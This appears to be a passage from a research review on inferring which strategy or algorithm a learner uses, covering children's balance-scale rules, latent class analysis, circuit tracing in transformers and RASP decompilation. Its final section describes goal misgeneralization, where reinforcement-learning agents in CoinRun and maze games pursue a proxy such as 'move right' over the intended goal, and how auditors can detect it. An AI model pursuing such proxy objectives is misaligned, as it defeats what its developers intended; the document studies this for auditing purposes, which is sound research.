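| 5 weights at distance 1 | 2 weights at distance 3 | left | left | right |
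| 3 weights at distance 2 | 2 weights at distance 3 | left | balance | balance |
| 4 weights at distance 1 | 2 weights at distance 2 | left | left | balance |

The first and third problems separate adding from Rules I and II but not from Rule IV, which multiplies. The second and fourth do the reverse, so a test needs problems of both kinds.

Suppose adding gives the wrong answer on only three of the 12 conflict problems in a test. A child who always adds then has three mismatches with Rule IV, which is within Siegler's cutoff, and counts as someone who multiplies but sometimes slips. With more such problems, the child would probably count as using Rule III, which predicts guessing on conflict problems and so fits almost any answers to them.

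The length of the candidate list can change a study's conclusions. In *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2014) had 62 students sort lines of different lengths and slopes into four categories. They wanted to know how many students combined length and slope into one overall judgment, and how many applied separate rules such as "long and steep". Earlier studies had typically compared one model of the first kind with two of the second, using only the lines from training. Donkin and colleagues compared 27 models and also had students sort 125 new lines, without feedback, whose combinations of length and slope were rare or absent in training.

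The usual method would have put 89% of the students in the group that combined the two features. With the longer list, the new lines and a requirement for clear evidence, the figure was 48%. The three changes were introduced together, so the drop can't be attributed to the longer list alone.

Transformers can also follow a strategy missing from the usual list. Earlier research on the handwritten-character task contrasted copying a label from the input with recalling it from training regardless of the input. The model that Singh and colleagues trained ended up recalling labels from training, but only when the right label was in the input. Swapping the labels, as they did, can't distinguish this strategy from pure recall, but two further tests did. When the input contained neither a matching character nor the right label, pure recall should still have worked, but the model's accuracy was barely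 above chance. When the researchers put the right label back, attached to the wrong character, the model chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time.

New items work well when researchers suspect a particular strategy or know which inputs they have neglected, but are less useful when they have no idea what is missing.

### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis estimates the strategies from the answers, so researchers don't have to list them first. It assumes that the learners fall into a small number of groups, or classes, and that within a class each answer has a fixed probability. In 2015, Hofman, Visser and colleagues gave the probability of a child's full set of answers as

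P(answers) = Σ P(class) × Π P(answer to item | class)

with the sum over the classes and the product over the items. The analysis has four steps:

1. Choose a number of classes.

2. Find the class sizes and answer probabilities that make the observed answers most likely.

3. Repeat with more classes, and keep the number with the lowest Bayesian information criterion.

4. Look at the answer probabilities in each class to see which rule, if any, they resemble.

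For example, suppose 60% of children ignore distance and 40% use it, and everyone slips on 5% of problems. On four problems where only the distances differ, a child who ignores distance should say "balance" almost every time, and a child who uses it almost never. Saying "balance" exactly twice is equally unlikely in both classes, so the child's probabilities of belonging to them stay at 60% and 40%. Only about 1.4% of children should answer this way. If 10% do, slips can't explain it, and a third class will improve the fit. Applying a fixed cutoff to each child separately would miss this.

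Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, applied the method to 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8. Some of the rules they found differed from Siegler's. No class used the correct rule, and the rules in the transitional period were hard to identify.

Jansen and van der Maas also analyzed simulated answers from McClelland's neural network, which McClelland and Jenkins had credited with reproducing the essence of Siegler's findings. The latent class models did not fit the network's answers, and they concluded that rules cannot characterize its behavior. So a network could appear to use rules when the researcher scored it against Siegler's list, but not when the analysis allowed for other rules and tested the fit.

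In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues (2007) studied a later network of a different type, which added units as it learned. It learned some of the rules people use, along with others that nobody had seen in people. Jansen and colleagues report that the rules it shared with people were Rule I, Rule II and the addition rule.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such classes. In *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, Shultz and Takane (2007) argue that latent class analysis tends to produce small, unreliable classes that are hard to interpret, and that researchers should discount them. In their reply, *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen (2007) report simulations in which the method detected small classes reliably. They add that Siegler's own procedure is similar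 to a very restricted latent class analysis, so returning to it would not avoid the problem.

Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, object to the assumption of separate classes. A child or a network might gradually become more sensitive to distance without ever switching rules. They also show that the results can change with the constraints researchers impose to limit the number of parameters. In their view, the poor fit to McClelland's network could mean that the network's behavior is systematic but graded, as they would expect.

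Hofman and colleagues' results suggest that both sides are partly right. In a paper test taken by 779 children, they found nine classes, six of which resembled recognizable rules and three of which were hard to interpret. In an online game with feedback, rewards and a 20-second limit, they found four classes, none of which matched the rules from earlier research. The average probability that a child belonged to their assigned class was only about 0.6. The children also tended to do better when the products on the two sides were further apart, as expected under graded sensitivity. A class therefore describes some of the answers, and may not correspond to a strategy that anyone followed.

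Latent class analysis also needs many learners who have answered the same items. A study with one training run has too few learners, though checkpoints from many runs might provide enough.

### Absolute misfit

An absolute test of the best candidate avoids the problem in the coin example. If the coin lands heads 40% of the time, 100 flips should give about 40 heads, with a standard deviation of 4.9. Fifty heads is two standard deviations too many, which is suspicious but could be chance. With 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the gap is more than six standard deviations, and the candidate is clearly wrong. More data helps with this test, even though it only increased confidence in the wrong candidate when the two were compared with each other.

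The test is easier for a transformer in one respect, because researchers can read its probabilities directly. With no sampling noise, a model that followed a candidate exactly would be at distance zero. Real models never reach zero because training leaves small errors. Comparing two models that differ only in their random seed would show roughly how large these errors usually are. A relative distance can't reveal a missing strategy, because it ignores how far the model is from the line between the candidates.

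Residuals, the differences between the learner's answers and the candidate's on individual inputs, can show where the candidate fails. A child who adds makes all three "slips" on the same kind of problem, while real slips would be scattered. But residuals don't show what the missing strategy is, and there are none if it gives the same answers as the candidate on every test input.

### Predictive ceilings

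With people, or with a language model that returns only its choices, researchers can't tell directly how much of the misfit is noise. They can estimate it by training a flexible neural network to predict the choices. If the network predicts new choices better than the theory does, some of the theory's misfit is structure rather than noise. The network's accuracy estimates the ceiling, which is the best accuracy possible from the same information.

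Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, did this with 1,392 people who chose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. After four instructed trials, a player had either one free choice or six. People choose less predictably when they have six, as if they were choosing at random to learn about the machines. The standard model's decision-noise term is also higher when fitted to the six-choice games. The researchers wanted to know whether this was real randomness or a strategy that the model lacked.

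They measured fit by McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (average log loss of the model) ÷ (average log loss of guessing)

Guessing at random between two machines gives a log loss of 0.693. The standard model's loss was 0.543, a pseudo-R² of 0.217, while the seven neural networks had pseudo-R² values between 0.312 and 0.385. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to people's actual choices was 58% for the standard model and 65% for the best network. Some of the behavior treated as noise in the standard model was therefore predictable.

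The networks still predicted first choices less accurately when players had six free choices (75.9%) than when they had one (81.9%). This gap of 6.0 percentage points compares with 6.1 for the standard model, fitted to each person separately. Luo and colleagues conclude that the extra variability is substantially random.

Much of the networks' improvement seems to come from capturing differences between people. Without information about who was playing, the networks reached 81.1% and 73.1% accuracy, almost the same as the 80.7% and 73.2% of a standard model fitted to everyone at once. So their higher pseudo-R² doesn't necessarily mean that a strategy is missing from the list, since several familiar strategies used in different proportions could also produce it.

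A ceiling estimated this way can also be too low, because a better network or more information about the players might reveal further structure. It holds only for the kind of task the network was trained on. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned 14 language models on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. For new participants in those experiments, the eight models they mainly compared had losses between 0.509 and 0.537, as if they had all hit the same ceiling. On 18 new experiments, the same models' losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Oh and Gobet therefore trust such a ceiling only for the kinds of experiment in the training data, and they stress that these models do not explain how people choose.

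### Searching where the ceiling beats the theory

A ceiling becomes more useful if researchers look for the cases where the flexible network and the theory disagree. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) gives a procedure for this. Researchers fit a simple theory and a neural network to the same large dataset, find the cases where their predictions differ most, add something to the theory that would account for those cases, and repeat until the two predict about equally well.

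The obvious alternative is to look at the cases where the theory's prediction is furthest from the data. Let f be the true probability of a choice, g the theory's prediction and y the observed choice, which is f plus noise with variance σ². Then

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

In a large dataset, the biggest differences between y and g will mostly be cases with unusually large noise. If f̂ is the network's prediction, then comparing it with the theory gives

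average of (f̂ − g)² = average of [(f − g)² + 2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²]

The second measure contains the network's errors instead of the noise in individual choices. Suppose people choose each option half the time and the theory is off by 0.10. Its squared error is 0.01, but a single choice has a variance of 0.25, so noise makes up 96% of the first measure. If the network is off by 0.05 and its errors are unrelated to the theory's, they make up only 20% of the second.

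Agrawal and colleagues applied the procedure to 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about which pedestrians a self-driving car should save. One of the largest differences between their theory and the data was in a dilemma between saving four people and saving a dog and three cats. More than 99% of the 649 respondents apparently chose to save the animals. The theory and the network both predicted the opposite, so the researchers suspected a problem with the data rather than the theory.

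The researchers found gaps in the theory by examining where it disagreed with the network. Adding principles about differences between the two groups of pedestrians, such as age and sex, removed much of the disagreement. They also found three more specific effects, including one they call criminal dehumanization, and confirmed them in separate preregistered experiments.

The procedure needs a great deal of data, because with small samples the neural network predicted worse than the simple theory. A person also has to work out what the disagreements have in common. If the network and the theory make the same error, f̂ − g is zero and the procedure doesn't flag the case. If a transformer's probabilities are available, researchers can skip the second network and compare the candidate with the transformer itself.

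### Joint trajectory PCA

Carroll and colleagues looked for the main differences between their regression transformers before comparing them with any candidate. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Their version, joint trajectory PCA, works as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of inputs. They used 512 sequences from the one task that all their models had in common.

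2. Run each checkpoint on these inputs and write its outputs in a row. Each sequence calls for 16 predictions, so a row has 8,192 numbers.

3. Stack the rows from all checkpoints of all models into one table. With 2,203 checkpoints for each of 24 models, the table has about 53,000 rows.

4. Subtract the average of each column, so that only differences between checkpoints remain.

5. Find the direction in which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives both.

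6. Plot each checkpoint by its position along these two directions. Joining the points for one model gives a path that shows how its behavior changed.

7. Compute the outputs of dMMSE and ridge regression on the same inputs, and mark them on the plot.

The candidates are used only at the last step, so they don't influence the directions. The first direction mostly followed the models' loss on the shared task, so it measures training progress. The second corresponded to the difference between dMMSE, the memorizing predictor, and ridge, the generalizing one. Transient generalization appeared on this plot as a path that bent toward ridge on its way to dMMSE.

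This is good evidence that the contrast between memorizing and generalizing does not come from the researchers' choice of those two candidates. A strategy missing from the list might also appear on such a plot as a place where many paths slow down or turn with no candidate nearby.

However, the two directions account for only 27.5% of the variance. Two checkpoints at the same position on the plot can still differ in the other 8,190 dimensions. If every checkpoint were a blend of the same three predictors, two directions would capture all the variance, so the models' behavior must have varied in other ways. Some of the remaining variance is expected because each list of tasks has its own dMMSE predictor. The low percentage therefore doesn't show that the models used unlisted strategies, but such strategies could account for much of the remaining variance.

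Carroll and colleagues also warn that the bends in such plots can be artifacts, because PCA turns even a random walk into smooth curves with turning points. They trust the bend toward ridge because it coincided with the fall and rise of the loss on new tasks, which they had measured separately. The paths looked quite different when the researchers used only evenly spaced checkpoints, which give less weight to early training. PCA also doesn't label the directions it finds. The researchers recognized the second one because they already had formulas for the predictors it separates.

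### Open-world fingerprinting

None of these methods includes a fixed procedure for deciding that a strategy is missing and adding it to the list. Kruger and colleagues designed such a procedure for network software. They treat each implementation as a finite state machine, which has a limited number of states and whose output and next state depend only on its current state and input. A fingerprint is a set of input sequences that together distinguish every pair of machines on the list.

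Suppose the list contains machines A and B, and an unknown device runs a third machine, C. The algorithm, INFERNAL, has three steps:

1. Identify. It sends "hello" twice. A would answer "hello" both times, while B would answer "hello" and then "error". The device answers as B would, so B is the provisional match.

2. Check conformance. It sends many other sequences and compares the replies with B's. After "hello", a key exchange, "hello" and "hello", the device's reply differs from B's, so the match fails.

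3. Learn. It builds a model of the device from further queries, reusing what it can from A and B, and adds the new model to the list.

If the device passes the second step, the algorithm accepts the match and skips the third step. In the TLS experiment, the algorithm misclassified no implementations when it started with 21 of the 22 models. When it started with 11, it misclassified 0.7% of the implementations and needed 3.5 million interactions. When the researchers instead learned a model of every implementation from scratch, they misclassified 32.9% and needed 14.2 million interactions.

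The conformance check is the weak point. The researchers prove that the algorithm classifies everything correctly if this check is adequate, but a check that omits the sequence that would reveal a mismatch will accept a wrong match. This is a practical problem even for small machines. In one test, learning from scratch produced incorrect models for 75.9% of the implementations after about 2.6 million interactions, because the checks had missed some of the implementations' behavior.

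The first two steps carry over to transformers fairly well. A checkpoint gives the same probabilities for the same input and starts afresh on each new one, much as the algorithm requires of a device. Researchers would have to replace exact agreement with a tolerance, and they should choose the inputs for the second step separately from those used to pick the candidate. The third step doesn't carry over, because the learning method builds finite state machines from exact outputs. If a checkpoint fails the check, someone still has to guess the new algorithm or train another network that imitates the outputs without explaining them.

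## Whether matching outputs reveals the internal algorithm

A checkpoint can match a candidate predictor on every test input and still compute its predictions differently. To conclude that the two share an algorithm, a researcher has to make two inferences. The first is that they also agree on untested inputs, and so compute the same function. The second is that they compute it by the same steps.

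### From outputs to function to algorithm

Different procedures can check whether a list of ten numbers, each from 1 to 10, contains every number exactly once. One sorts the list and compares the result with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Another checks for duplicates, because a list of ten such numbers without duplicates must contain all ten.

Outputs can be evidence of which function a program computes if the tests include inputs on which the candidate functions are likely to differ. Of the 10 billion possible lists, only 3,628,800 contain every number once. A program that always answers "no" would be right on 99.96% of random lists, so a useful test needs plenty of lists for which the answer is "yes", along with near misses. Even then, a researcher would have to try all 10 billion lists to be certain that two programs always agree. Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain sequences have 256 symbols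 from an alphabet of ten, so testing every possible sequence is impossible.

Knowing which function a model computes doesn't establish which algorithm it uses, because different algorithms can compute the same function. Sorting and looking for duplicates, for example, give the same answer for every list. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) explains the problem using Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same kind of machinery. Comparing outputs can establish weak equivalence at most. A candidate predictor is also only a function, so the formula for 2-Gen, for instance, doesn't specify how a network should count the transitions.

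Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used the list problem to test whether internal evidence can distinguish such procedures. They wrote six programs, four based on sorting and two on finding duplicates, and built 100 transformers to carry out each program. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. They then measured how well a linear formula could convert one network's internal activity into another's. Their score is 1 if networks are as similar across two groups as within them, and 0 if the groups are always distinguishable. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and finding duplicates. The intermediate score of 0.43 shows that whether two ways of sorting count as the same algorithm depends on how much detail is used to describe them.

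In an even stricter case, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two small networks whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input (*The price of knowing how a network computes*). One has units that feed back into each other, and the other is a chain that passes signals only forward. A researcher who only sets the input and reads the output can't tell which network produced the results, however many trials they run. If they also record one internal unit, 17 trials give odds of about 20 to 1 for the right network. The probabilities match only when the outputs are read after a particular delay, so a researcher who could choose other delays might not need the internal recording.

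### Tracing four circuits

In practice, a model's outputs can still be a good indication of its internal algorithm. The best evidence comes from Gibson and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each of the four phases in their Markov-chain experiments.

Each of their transformer's two layers has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Every block adds its output to a running total that later blocks read. This makes it possible to draw the transformer as a graph, with 23 connections once the parts of each attention block are separated. The researchers traced the circuits as follows:

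1. Run the model on 512 sequences and record the vector that each connection carries.

2. Ablate one connection by replacing its vector with the average over those sequences. This removes whatever the connection carried about the particular sequence.

3. Measure the KL divergence between the original predictions and the new ones, and repeat for every connection.

4. Keep the connections whose effect, on a normalized scale, is above 0.25.

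5. Ablate all the others at once, then add or remove single connections to check that the circuit is sufficient and that it needs each of its parts.

The two circuits based on single symbols are simple. For 1-Gen, the first attention block averages over the whole sequence to get each symbol's frequency, and the first MLP turns the frequencies into a prediction. The current symbol has almost no influence, as the formula for 1-Gen requires. For 1-Mem, the network computes the same average, but the two MLPs combine it with the current symbol to retrieve probabilities from a stored table.

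The 2-Gen circuit matches the current symbol to earlier occurrences of it and uses the symbols that followed them. Suppose the sequence is A B A B A B A. The first attention block attaches to each position a copy of the symbol before it, so each B carries the label "after A". The current symbol is A, so the second attention block attends to the three B's with that label and averages them. The second MLP converts the result into probabilities. Researchers call this arrangement a statistical induction head.

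The 2-Mem circuit starts with the same pairs but pools them instead of searching for a match. The first MLP converts each pair of neighboring symbols into a vector, and the second attention block averages these vectors over the sequence. Gibson and colleagues call the average a task vector because it indicates which chain probably produced the sequence. The second MLP combines the task vector with the current symbol to predict the next one.

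Pooling works only if the first MLP gives each pair its own code. In both A B A B A B A and A A B B B A A, three of the six pairs start with A and three end with A. If the code for a pair were the sum of a code for its first symbol and a code for its second, both sequences would have the same average. The network could not distinguish the first sequence, which always switches symbols, from the second, which mostly repeats them.

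### Swapping the summary

Ablation shows that a connection matters, but not what information it carries. To find out what the summary contains, Gibson and colleagues used patching, which replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity recorded on another input. They ran the model on a sequence from one chain and saved the summary. They then ran it on a sequence from a second chain and replaced that sequence's summary with the saved one.

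The model now applied the first chain's table to the current symbol of its input, although that input came from the second chain. Suppose the input ends in A and comes from a chain that repeats its current symbol 90% of the time. The model would normally give B a probability of 0.10. With a vector saved from a chain that switches 90% of the time, it should give B a probability of 0.90. If the saved vector had contained a finished prediction rather than a summary of the chain, the model would have predicted what should follow the last symbol of the other sequence.

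A similar swap of the first attention block's output worked for 1-Mem. The researchers also trained linear decoders to read information from the 2-Mem summary. The results suggest that the summary records how likely each training chain is, rather than the pair frequencies themselves. This is close to the posterior in the formula for 2-Mem, so the network matches the candidate at an intermediate step as well as in its outputs.

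Gibson and colleagues traced the two memorizing circuits in a model trained on 32 chains. In models trained on 64 and 128 chains, the 2-Mem circuit alone reproduced the predictions poorly, and the researchers had to add many more connections to recover the performance. Swapping the summary still had the expected effect, so the general description holds, but the label 2-Mem covers networks with noticeably different wiring.

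### One behavior from two circuits

The same experiments show that matching outputs do not always reveal the internal circuit. Gibson and colleagues tested the limits of memorization in a small network that could only pool pairs into a summary, not match earlier occurrences of the current symbol. When they trained it on enough different chains, its loss approached that of 2-Gen on both training and new chains. For an alphabet of ten symbols, which has 100 possible pairs, the summary needed about 100 numbers. The network could then read the pair frequencies from the summary instead of using it to recognize a stored chain.

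The same was true in the full transformer when its second attention block was forced to attend equally to every position, which rules out matching. With vectors of about 100 numbers instead of the usual 64, all four phases appeared, including 2-Gen. A model whose outputs match 2-Gen could therefore be using either the matching circuit or the pooling circuit.

The researchers had to restrict the network to get this result. Their ordinary transformer formed the matching circuit, and they conclude that generalizing by pooling has much stronger requirements. So a match to 2-Gen is still good evidence of matching in an ordinary transformer, but that is because researchers have looked inside similar models. A researcher who had only the outputs of an unfamiliar architecture would not have that evidence.

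The pooling circuit also shows why internal evidence should be combined with behavioral evidence. The same circuit produces memorization when there are few training chains and generalization when there are many, so finding it does not establish that the network has memorized anything.

### Tracking shuffled objects

Ordinary training can also produce different algorithms for the same task. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow three or five objects through a series of shuffles and to give their order after each one. They considered four algorithms:

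- The sequential algorithm applies one shuffle per layer, from left to right.
- The parallel algorithm finds the order in a fixed number of layers, whatever the length of the sequence.
- The associative algorithm combines neighboring shuffles, then neighboring pairs, then groups of four, and so on.
- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which is called the parity, and finds the rest of the answer associatively.

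The associative algorithm can combine 100 shuffles in seven rounds, because each round doubles the length of the groups. The sequential algorithm would need about 100 layers, and the main model in the study has only 12. Parity is useful because it halves the possible orders. For example, an even number of swaps can produce only three of the six possible orders of three objects.

All four algorithms compute the same function, so Li, Guo and Andreas worked out what signs each would leave inside a network. One test used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. If a model uses the parity-associative algorithm, a probe should read the parity from an early layer, long before the full order is available. In associative models, probes could not read the parity before the final layer, and in some of these models they could not read it even there.

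In the other test, which used patching, the researchers changed the first shuffle in a sequence, which changed the answer. They then restored the original activity at one layer, from the start of the sequence up to some position, and checked whether the original answer came back. In an associative model, information about the first shuffle travels twice as far with each layer, so the stretch they had to restore grew exponentially with depth. In a parity-associative model, the parity reaches the end of the sequence in an early layer, so restoring earlier positions in the deeper layers brought back the rest of the answer but left the parity wrong.

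Every model the researchers classified learned either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm, and the two tests always agreed about which. They found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithm. Sometimes two models learned different algorithms when only the order of their training data differed. The researchers stress that these internal patterns are necessary for each algorithm but not sufficient, because the real mechanism is probably more complicated than either description.

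The algorithm a model learned affected how well it generalized. Associative and parity-associative models were both nearly perfect on sequences up to about the training length of 100 shuffles. Both became much less accurate beyond some greater length, which was generally longer for associative models. In parity-associative models, the order went wrong at a shorter length than the parity did, whereas in associative models both failed at the same length.

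These errors can reveal which algorithm a network uses, because real networks implement their algorithms imperfectly and the mistakes depend on the steps. Two perfect implementations would give the same outputs. The models also differ early in training. Those that end up with the parity-associative algorithm first learn to get the parity right over the whole sequence and only then learn the order, while the others improve on both together. After establishing the link between errors and algorithms, Li, Guo and Andreas classified further models by their errors after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the internal patterns to develop.

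Earlier training could influence which algorithm a model learned. Training a model on parity alone before the main task led it to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even when it would otherwise have learned the associative one. Pretraining on artificial documents with a simple topic structure always led to an associative algorithm, but pretraining on random sequences made no difference.

### Turning a transformer into a program

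Probing and patching, as Li, Guo and Andreas used them, require a list of possible algorithms, so they can miss a strategy that isn't on the list. One way to avoid this is to translate the network itself into code. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Some process each position separately, and others gather information across positions, as attention does. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduces a restricted version, RASP-L, and explains that short RASP programs describe functions that transformers can easily represent.

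Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate trained transformers into a related language in two stages. They first rewrite the whole network as a program. The rewriting is exact if a fixed formula can replace the step that rescales each vector, which is approximately true of many of their models. The program is far too long to read because it includes every path through the network, so they then remove lines that hardly affect the predictions and replace learned operations with simple ones where they can. They accept the simplified program if its predictions match the model's at every position that counts, on at least 90% of inputs.

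For example, one four-layer transformer was trained to find the most frequent character in a string. Its full program had 16,201,616 lines, and the simplified one had three. The simplified program computes the share of each character in the string, uses the shares as scores and outputs the character with the highest score. The full program for a one-layer transformer had only 56 lines and was reduced to an equivalent program. From a transformer that copies strings without repeated characters, the method recovered an induction head like the one in the 2-Gen circuit.

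The method mostly worked on models that could handle longer inputs than those in training:

| Type of task | Models that handled longer inputs | Models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 translated | 0 of 3 translated |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 translated | 0 of 3 translated |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the models that failed on longer inputs rely on tangled heuristics that no short program can describe. But failing to find a program is weak evidence of this, because the method also failed on five models that did generalize. The method translated models that recognize parentheses nested up to two, four and twelve deep into programs, but not the model for three deep, where the fixed rescaling formula didn't work.

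They also extracted two different programs from transformers trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighboring characters repeats. One program processes characters in groups of three at each position, and the other relies entirely on gathering information across positions. These programs are a more natural example of two mechanisms for one task than a transformer with restricted attention, although with a 90% match, the two models could still differ on some inputs.

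The last check in this method also compares outputs, but a match here is stronger evidence than a match with a candidate predictor, which is a researcher's guess. These programs start from the network's own weights, so most of what survives the pruning corresponds to something in the network.

*Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP*, also from 2026, takes the opposite approach and starts with a program. The method runs a RASP-L program for the task, records its intermediate values and trains probes to find them in the transformer's activity. For the list problem, a sorting program would have the sorted list as an intermediate value, while one that looks for duplicates might have a count of each number. Linear probes could recover the intermediate values for several algorithms.

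A successful probe shows only that a network contains the information, not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore also intervened on the parts of the activity that the probes read, and found that the transformers' high accuracy depended on them. This supports the proposed program, but another algorithm with some of the same intermediate values could pass the same test.

### Several explanations for one network

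Full access to a network doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, using networks small enough to check every possible explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the usual causal tests on the same network.

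A circuit can also vary while the outputs stay much the same. A study by He and colleagues compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. The task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". At the end of training, all ten models were between 91% and 99% accurate. The researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads, the separate units within an attention block, that determined the answer on more than 90% of prompts. This set contained one head in two runs, two heads in four runs, three heads in three runs and five heads in the remaining run.

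In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onward, while the share of prompts on which the best single head determined the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. A plot of distances to candidate predictors could stay flat throughout such a change.

But a different number of heads isn't necessarily a different algorithm, because a network can spread the same computation over more parts. Sun and Toneva found that, on the same sentence task, Pythia models of very different sizes had similar internal activity, even though earlier research had found that the larger ones use more components. Their similarity score averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. By this measure, models of different sizes in the same family mostly share a method, but the two families solve the task in different ways.

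### When outputs are enough

Whether a researcher needs internal evidence depends on the claim. A close match is enough to support a claim about what a model will output on inputs like the ones tested, whatever the mechanism. The phase maps are claims of this kind. For example, a model that generalizes to new Markov chains and later stops has lost that ability, whether it was matching or pooling.

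Claims about very different inputs need more support. The shuffle-tracking models agreed on sequences of the training length but diverged on longer ones. A researcher can test longer sequences directly. When direct testing isn't possible, knowing the algorithm helps predict what will fail and how.

Internal evidence matters most for claims about what would happen if someone changed the network or its training. Gibson and colleagues could slow one side of the race between circuits only because they knew that 2-Gen depends on attention to the preceding symbol. The same intervention might have a different effect on a network that generalizes by pooling, even if its outputs were identical beforehand.

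Such evidence also needs careful statistical testing. When He and colleagues used 100 prompts to estimate how well sets of heads worked, they accepted 38% of the claims that were false by half a percentage point. In seven larger language models, they used a stricter test that limits the chance of a false claim to 5%. Confirming that some small set of heads was sufficient took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. Showing that no pair of heads was sufficient took 100,000 to 300,000, because they had to rule out every pair.

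## Auditing learned objectives with candidate predictions

A candidate can be an objective, such as "reach the coin" or "get a high mark", rather than a formula for the next symbol, provided the objective implies what a system pursuing it would choose in a given situation. An auditor can then compare a model's choices with the ones each candidate objective predicts. The candidates usually include the objective the developers intended and one or more proxies that would have earned nearly the same reward in training.

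As with other candidates, only situations where the predictions differ are informative. Suppose the intended objective gives the observed choice a probability of 0.9 and a proxy gives it 0.1. The choice is nine times as likely under the intended objective, so three such choices yield odds of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. If both objectives give the observed choice the same probability, even a thousand such choices leave the odds unchanged. Predictions that nearly agree provide little evidence. If the objectives give a choice probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89, and the model makes it in 900 of 1,000 cases, the odds are only 1.7 to 1.

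The odds of 729 to 1 depend on how reliably the auditor assumes a model pursues its objective. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the same three choices yield odds of about 13 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent, which they aren't if the auditor poses almost the same situation three times. The odds compare only the listed objectives, so they can favor one of them even if the model is following an unlisted one.

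### Games with a misleading cue

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested networks trained by reinforcement learning to play simple video games. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes to earn more. In CoinRun, the agent (the trained player) starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "move right" predicted the same moves.

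The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization: the agent stays competent in the new situation, but its behavior fits a different goal from the one that training rewarded. Three other games had a similar design:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
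|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the maze with a line, the training reward doesn't determine which choice is right, because color and shape always appeared together during training. An auditor would therefore need to know what the designers intended.

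For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues also considered a second proxy, "go to the wall", because the coin had always been next to a wall during training. To test it, they made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through, as "move right" predicts. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. An auditor who inferred the objective from the critic would have predicted the agent's behavior incorrectly.

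Putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Like an audit, training needs situations where the objectives lead to different behavior, and rare ones may not be enough. Suppose the coin is at the end in 999 of every 1,000 levels. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the available reward on average, so training for average reward hardly corrects it. But in the remaining level, its regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward, can still be as large as the entire available reward.

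*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that an agent pursuing a proxy can come close to the best average reward but not to the smallest worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find the policy the theory describes.

Langosco and colleagues also carried out the full Bayesian calculation in a grid small enough to allow it, with one candidate objective, "reach this square", for each accessible square. They added an alternative with no objective, a "device" that follows a fixed rule for acting. They calculated a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, but only 7% for an agent that had memorized a single route and moved at random elsewhere. An audit needs an option like the device for systems that aren't pursuing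 any objective. The researchers warn that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define.

### Many rewards fit the same behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behavior, but multiple reward functions can explain the same behavior equally well. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites Ng and Russell (2000) for this result. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes any behavior optimal.

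Langosco and colleagues, following Amin and Singh, distinguish two sources of this ambiguity. First, some rewards differ only in form. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of possible behaviors, so an auditor rarely needs to tell the two versions apart. Second, some rewards match only in the situations observed so far, as "get the coin" and "move right" did, and a new situation can distinguish them.

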